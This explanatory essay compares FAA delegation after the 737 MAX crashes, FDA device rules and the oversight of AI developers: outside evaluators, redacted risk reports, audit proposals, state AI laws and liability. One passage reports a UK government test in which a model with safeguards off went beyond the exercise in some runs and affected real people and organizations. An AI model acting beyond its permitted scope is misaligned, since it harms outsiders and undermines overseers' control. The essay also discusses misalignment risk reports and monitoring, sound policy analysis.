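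Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. FAA rules forbid a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, but allow a major failure condition to depend on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on an assumption, consistent with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the other cockpit effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and false warnings about speed and altitude.

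Investigators for the House of Representatives and the Transportation Department's inspector general established much of what the reviewers knew:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Several of Boeing's delegates knew about this test, and none of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS outside the company as part of an older system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegate agreed with the idea.
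- Some FAA flight test staff knew about the 2016 expansion. Key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, and the safety assessment that Boeing had given the FAA still described the 0.6-degree version.
- Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. What Boeing told the training officials later became the basis of a criminal case against the company.

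Meanwhile, according to the inspector general, the FAA delegated more of the program's certification plans to Boeing, from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

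The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A panel of international regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process, and recommended improving delegation rather than abandoning it. The House committee was much harsher, blaming faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. It also published a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing delegates who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

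The evidence against Boeing's form of delegation is strong, because people acting for the FAA had information that the FAA needed and kept it inside the company. It's less clear that government reviewers would have stopped the design. Some FAA staff knew about the larger tail movement and did not raise concerns, and after the first crash the agency had its own alarming estimate. House investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on another MAX issue, the protection of the rudder cables from engine debris.

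Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each delegate a company like Boeing selects. Delegates can talk to FAA staff directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

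In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its delegate unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

### Reviewers of AI models

AI developers use reviewers from inside and outside the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the argument, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published both reviews. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, though the independence of such a review is hard to judge.

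Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, so an evaluator should not hold Anthropic equity or depend on the company financially.

METR meets the financial test unusually well. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does accept large amounts of free model use. One of its funders is the UK's AI Security Institute, so the two bodies' opinions are not entirely independent.

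The UK institute is a government body that tests models itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test the institute ran on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own account on August 4, 2026, even though the episode reflected badly on both its testing setup and the model.

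The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Later that year, the US and UK institutes published the results of joint tests of two models and warned that their time and resources had been limited.

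| Reviewer | Access | Time | Right to publish | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything | Depends on the release schedule | The company decides | The company |
| METR, October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A fairly light review | Anthropic could redact or veto | Donations |
| METR, November 2026 assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Donations, plus free model use |
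| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes with safeguards off | Varies; 43 runs in the Mythos 5 test | Has published its own findings, including the incident report | UK government |
| US CAISI | Models before and after release, by agreement | Limited in the 2024 joint tests | Has published some results | US government |

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days.

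None of these outside reviewers corresponds to an aviation delegate. Boeing pays its delegates, who act with the FAA's authority. METR is not on a developer's payroll and has no regulatory authority. The government institutes are closest to a regulator's staff, but they depend on agreements for access, and no developer needs their approval to release a model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. In the first, METR judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. FAA auditors work much the same way when they return a plan to an applicant.

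The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic did not redact anything from the review. After the company commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but did not change its conclusions.

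Anthropic removed some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The November work was much more thorough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

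Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main omissions as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

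The remaining public evidence is mostly benchmark data. Scores on Anthropic's version of a composite index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider could accept these figures and still doubt the conclusion.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's judgment about severe risk rested partly on AI not having doubled the pace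 of development.

METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

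According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. This is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but the FAA can demand a manufacturer's confidential data, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let people with legal powers see the full evidence.

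METR also depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

### The author who resigned

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), his work covered 12 launches, and he wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic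 failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson's complaint was about how OpenAI works and doesn't show that any particular system card was false. As one departing employee, he may be wrong about the company's culture, but he was unusually well placed to know how much time the people checking a model had before its launch.

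Robinson had some of a delegate's responsibilities but few of the protections. If a Boeing delegate thinks a schedule is compromising a safety finding, she can call the FAA, and a supervisor who obstructs her breaks the law. Robinson worked only for OpenAI, and no agency was expecting his findings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't give them a regulator's authority over a release.

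The Boeing survey is a reason not to expect too much from formal protections. In 2016, 39 percent of the respondents perceived outside pressure, even though FAA rules already required companies to protect their delegates from it.

### A proposal for AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors who would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The auditors would examine whole companies as well as individual models. They would check developers' claims and compare developers' practices with regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

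The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has four assurance levels. At AI Assurance Level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At Level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. They don't think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. METR's November assessment resembles Level 2 in its depth of access but covered only one question.

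To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it.

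Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers, since METR's November assessment took only about 27 person-weeks. Delay is a stronger objection, because the assessment lasted eleven weeks and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less time. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance periodically and automating the monitoring of whatever changes quickly. A major release or incident would trigger an extra review. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it expires.

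A second objection is that auditors could leak secrets. The proposal's supporters reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. For the most sensitive material, part of an audit team could work at the company under a strict nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, with code names for work on unreleased models. Still, an auditor that works with several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

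Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has nearly the opposite worry. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. An FAA auditor can compare a project with DO-178C's objectives, but no equivalent objectives exist for this risk in AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could judge whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company. By that standard, the November assessment was only a partial success, since readers had to trust METR on the points that mattered most. But auditing and open investigation are compatible, and METR's work already includes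 some of both.

The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. METR lists about 25 technical staff, and the people best able to audit a frontier lab are often those the lab would most like to hire. Money is less of a constraint than it was, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, subcontracting and teams that combine several organizations, but acknowledge that expanding quickly could lower quality. They also want governments to create demand by requiring audits in procurement rules, especially for health and defense, where buyers might have their own evaluators.

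## Who answers in law for false or missing evidence

The FAA reads only a sample of each certification package, and METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, so both have to trust the company about the rest. In regulated industries, the company has legal reasons to be truthful, starting with a statement it must make to the regulator.

### Certifying an aircraft design

An aircraft maker applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the applicant must show that it meets every applicable requirement and give the FAA a statement certifying compliance. A federal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, requires a similar certification for the design data. If the design falls short of a standard, the applicant must certify that other features provide equivalent safety and that the FAA has agreed.

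The FAA's current rule against false statements is FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), in force since November 3, 2025. Suppose an engineer reports that a flight control program passed a test on all three of an aircraft's computers. The consequences depend on what she knew:

- *She never ran the test.* This is an intentionally false statement, and the FAA can impose a civil penalty or take away certificates.
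- *The program failed on the third computer and she left that out.* Knowingly omitting a material fact carries the same sanctions.
- *The test equipment was faulty and she believed the result.* The FAA can withdraw an approval that depended on the result, but the rule provides no penalty for an honest mistake.

*Falsification rulemaking*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, points out that in the first two cases the FAA can also act against approvals unrelated to the false document. Few of the older rules covered knowing omissions. The new rule does, and it also applies to documents that a company keeps only to show compliance. This matters for software because most of the 22 kinds of DO-178C records stay in the developer's files.

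Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The FAA considers criminal law a poor substitute for its own rule, which lets it act when someone lacks the care and judgment needed to hold a certificate.

The duty to disclose safety-critical information, which Congress added after the 737 MAX crashes, also covers any failure that an airliner's maker expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. The maker must report later discoveries that would materially change what it disclosed. A knowing violation costs up to $1 million, and the FAA must consider how long the company withheld the information when it sets the penalty. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly lies about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf, a sanction that matters most to test pilots and technical pilots.

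Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain failures, such as fires and some engine and control problems, within 24 hours of confirming them. It must also keep production quality records for at least five years, or ten for critical parts. The FAA can reinspect a design at any time and suspend or revoke the certificate if safety requires it.

### The case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, the 737 MAX software discussed in the previous section. Because the charge concerned what Boeing told the regulator, prosecutors did not have to prove that the design was unsafe.

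On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, one of the two employees, with fraud, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

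On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Department of Justice's chronology of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records what followed. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July. In December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, objecting to how the parties would choose an independent monitor and to the small role the deal gave the court.

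The department then gave up on a conviction and, on May 29, 2025, signed a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion. Fortune's *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge over two 737 Max jetliner* (2025) reports that Boeing would pay a further $243.6 million penalty, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive* reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. This was a reasonable worry after Forkner's acquittal. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal.

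Other families fought the dismissal. O'Connor found their arguments compelling but believed precedent prevented him from blocking it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and he dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. In May it refused to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

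More than seven years after the second crash, the company has not been convicted of deceiving the FAA, although it admitted that its employees did so. The prosecution is therefore rather weak evidence that criminal law deters large manufacturers from making false statements.

Regulators grounded Boeing's MAX for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at about $18.6 billion, roughly 17 times the value of the 2025 agreement. The FAA could ground the aircraft for safety reasons alone, without proving that anyone had lied.

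Certification hasn't protected Boeing from the families' civil claims either. In August 2026, Boeing was preparing for a third damages trial over the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Law360, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*). But that same month, a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors and officers over the safety problems that led to the Alaska Airlines accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

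### What a device maker signs and reports

A company that files a 510(k) must state that, to the best of its knowledge, all the information in it is truthful and accurate and no material fact has been omitted. A responsible person at the company must sign the statement, and the FDA doesn't accept the signature of a consultant who prepared the file.

If the FDA finds a pattern of untrue statements, it can stop reviewing the company's pending applications until the company has audited its data. It can also withdraw a premarket approval that rested on an untrue statement of material fact. Executives can be guilty of a misdemeanor under the food and drug law even if they didn't know about the violation. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1975 when it upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain that had rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent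 or correct the problem.

The maker's duties continue after the sale. The maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The deadline is five working days when the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Most of these reports go into a public database.

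Prosecutors enforce the reporting rules. In 2018, Olympus's medical subsidiary and a former executive pleaded guilty to distributing endoscopes after failing to file required reports about serious infections in patients. The company paid an $80 million fine and forfeited $5 million. Unlike Boeing, it was convicted, and its case concerned missing evidence rather than a false statement. A missing report is probably easier to prove than a false statement, since prosecutors only need to show that the company knew of the infections and missed the deadline.

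A device maker that corrects or removes a product to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days. The action usually counts as a recall, even if the maker only sends out a software update. If OpenAI had been selling GPT-4o as a treatment for depression, its withdrawal of the flattering version in April 2025 would probably have counted as one. The FDA can order a recall, but makers start most of them. Makers must also keep quality records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it.

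### When approval protects the maker

The FDA's permission can also stop an injured patient from suing. The extent of this protection depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device, as two Supreme Court cases about the same company show.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed a defective wire. Medtronic, which had brought the pacemaker to market through the 510(k) route, argued that federal law barred her suit because states may not impose device safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The Court rejected that argument because the FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to older devices but had never required its particular design.

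*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, and the Supreme Court ruled against Riegel by eight votes to one. The FDA had examined the design and required Medtronic to make the catheter almost exactly as approved, so a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be imposing a requirement different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Congress had never meant to take away injured patients' right to sue.

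The Court noted in these cases that the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing a device for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission. Manufacturers whose devices received more scrutiny got more protection from lawsuits, which is defensible if the longer review catches most dangerous designs.

In a third case, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that the FDA is responsible for punishing fraud against the agency, and patients can't sue over it under state law.

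Frontier AI models need no premarket approval, so their developers can't claim the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. AI-enabled medical devices cleared through the 510(k) route are closer to the pacemaker in *Lohr*. Military suppliers have a separate protection, the government contractor defense, which a later section covers.

### What AI developers must publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and the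 extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer can put all of this in its system card, and the statute mentions system cards by name.

The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

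Most importantly for system cards, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes requirements that closely resemble California's, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Companies have 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according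 to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

These duties are much narrower than a device maker's. Both statutes define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A reportable incident can be smaller, but it must be of a certain kind, such as a loss of control over a model that leaves someone hurt. If a chatbot persuaded one user to take a fatal dose of medicine, the death would probably not qualify, whereas a device maker would have to report such a death. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) proposed the FDA's database of adverse events as a model for AI, but warned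 that vague criteria could produce too many reports. The states' narrow criteria could produce too few.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

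Under that chapter, a developer of the most capable models sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The public may get only a summary. Like a premarket submission, the model report is a confidential file sent to a regulator, but the developer doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

This is how the regimes in force in December 2026 compare:

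| Regime | Who makes the statement, and to whom | Cost of a false or missing statement | Reports after release | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The applicant certifies compliance to the FAA | Loss of certificates, civil penalties, prosecution | Specified failures, within 24 hours | Production quality records: 5 years, or 10 for critical parts |
| Devices | A responsible person at the maker signs for the FDA | Loss of approval, suspended reviews, prosecution | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days | The device's expected life, and at least 2 years |
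| AI in California | The developer publishes; no named person has to sign | Up to $1 million per violation | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | Full text of redacted documents: 5 years |
| AI under the EU code | The developer reports to the AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | 10 years |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about $1 million per violation in California and $1.5 billion in Europe.

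### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

It had not done so by early December 2026, as far as the public record shows. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that six months later the states were regulating AI more.

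Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 1, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws each allow for one, letting developers satisfy some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

### Consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading system card under existing law, which prohibits deceptive practices. These are claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

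In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News reported that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations and had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The investigation does not mean that either company broke the law.

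The subpoenas may matter more than any penalty, because they let a federal agency compel evidence that METR could see only with the developer's consent. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order that forbids the conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

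Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, securities law gives investors their own claim. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, which its chief executive, its financial officers and most of its directors must sign. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing contains an untrue statement of material fact, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but the people who signed can defend themselves by proving they investigated with reasonable care.

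This is the closest an AI developer comes to the aircraft applicant's certification. The people who signed Anthropic's statement answer for its announcement about AI-accelerated progress, but nobody has to sign a system card.

Investors can also sue over a system card, but they have to prove more. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important to a reasonable investor, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring charges for misleading investors, as it did against Boeing. After the first MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it had already identified MCAS as a safety issue. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the charges, without admitting wrongdoing.

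Many conclusions in system cards are opinions, such as Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is "low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. A developer that writes "we believe the risk is low" without mentioning that its own evaluators had disagreed and asked for another month of testing might therefore be liable, even if the executives who signed believed the statement. A single dissenting evaluator would probably not be enough, since reasonable investors know that experts disagree.

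Securities law has two large gaps as a safety measure. It compensates people who lost money on shares, not people the model injured. It also often permits pure silence, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie* (2024), so a company that says nothing about a danger is usually safer from investors' fraud claims than one that tells half the truth.

### Are system cards still voluntary?

System cards were largely voluntary in April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That spring, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making an experimental version available. California law now prohibits a large developer from releasing a new frontier model and waiting three weeks to describe its risk assessments.

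Most of the content in a long system card is still optional. SB 53 doesn't require results on honesty, bias, flattery or errors in ordinary work. A developer could comply with a few pages about catastrophic risk and some basic facts about the model. But an optional passage can still be deceptive under consumer law or mislead investors, so developers have more freedom to omit information than to misstate it. Government contracts can add further duties, as well as liability under the False Claims Act.

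A developer's own policy can also become binding. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't necessary for that model. Since 2026, California's attorney general has been able to take this kind of dispute to court, which also gives developers a reason to write vaguer policies.

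### The argument for liability

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have legal force in the United States. Their main precedent is a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

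Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a monitoring system costs $20 million and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $100 million and the developer should buy the system. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $10 million and it need not.

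Kierans and colleagues apply this reasoning to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of the framework's suggested actions is to have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. Because developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised to work with such standards, a court could treat a missing plan as evidence of negligence, even though the framework is voluntary. Good records would help a careful developer by showing what it had done.

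They also want a federal certification program that would cap the liability of developers who meet its standards. They base this proposal on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident.

Kierans and colleagues are right that courts treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, but they go too far when they write that a company without a halting plan would be liable for any damages that follow. An injured person would also have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that tort law applies only after the event and can't prevent every disaster.

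The nuclear comparison is also weaker than they suggest. A utility can't run a reactor without a license, so any utility that gets the liability cap must also go through government review. An AI developer with a voluntary certificate might get protection like Medtronic's in *Riegel* after a review closer to the 20-hour one in *Lohr*. A cap would make sense only if the certifiers could see confidential evidence and refuse a certificate.

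The EU is already extending uncapped liability to AI. It withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but its new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If the company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

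### Would developers write less down?

Hand's formula also explains why lawyers might advise a developer to keep quiet about risk. The developer's own risk assessment will often be the best evidence of *P*. If a company writes "we estimate a 1 in 500 chance", a future plaintiff can use that number to show that leaving out a safeguard was negligent. The company can avoid creating this evidence by never making an estimate.

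The same worry arose in aviation. The FAA's proposed falsification rule would have prohibited honest mistakes as well as lies and allowed action against unrelated certificates. Seven industry and pilots' associations objected, warning that people would stop reporting safety problems voluntarily. Their objection is evidence of what the industry feared, not of how many reports would have been lost. But the FAA, with decades of experience as a regulator, took it seriously enough to largely give way and adopt the narrower rule.

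Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. Pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally won't penalize an inadvertent violation reported within ten days. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. It gives pilots much less reason to hide an honest mistake, while deliberate falsification remains as risky as before.

The state AI laws use some of the same methods. California excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. New York keeps incident reports confidential, so other developers, and even other states, may not learn from an incident. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

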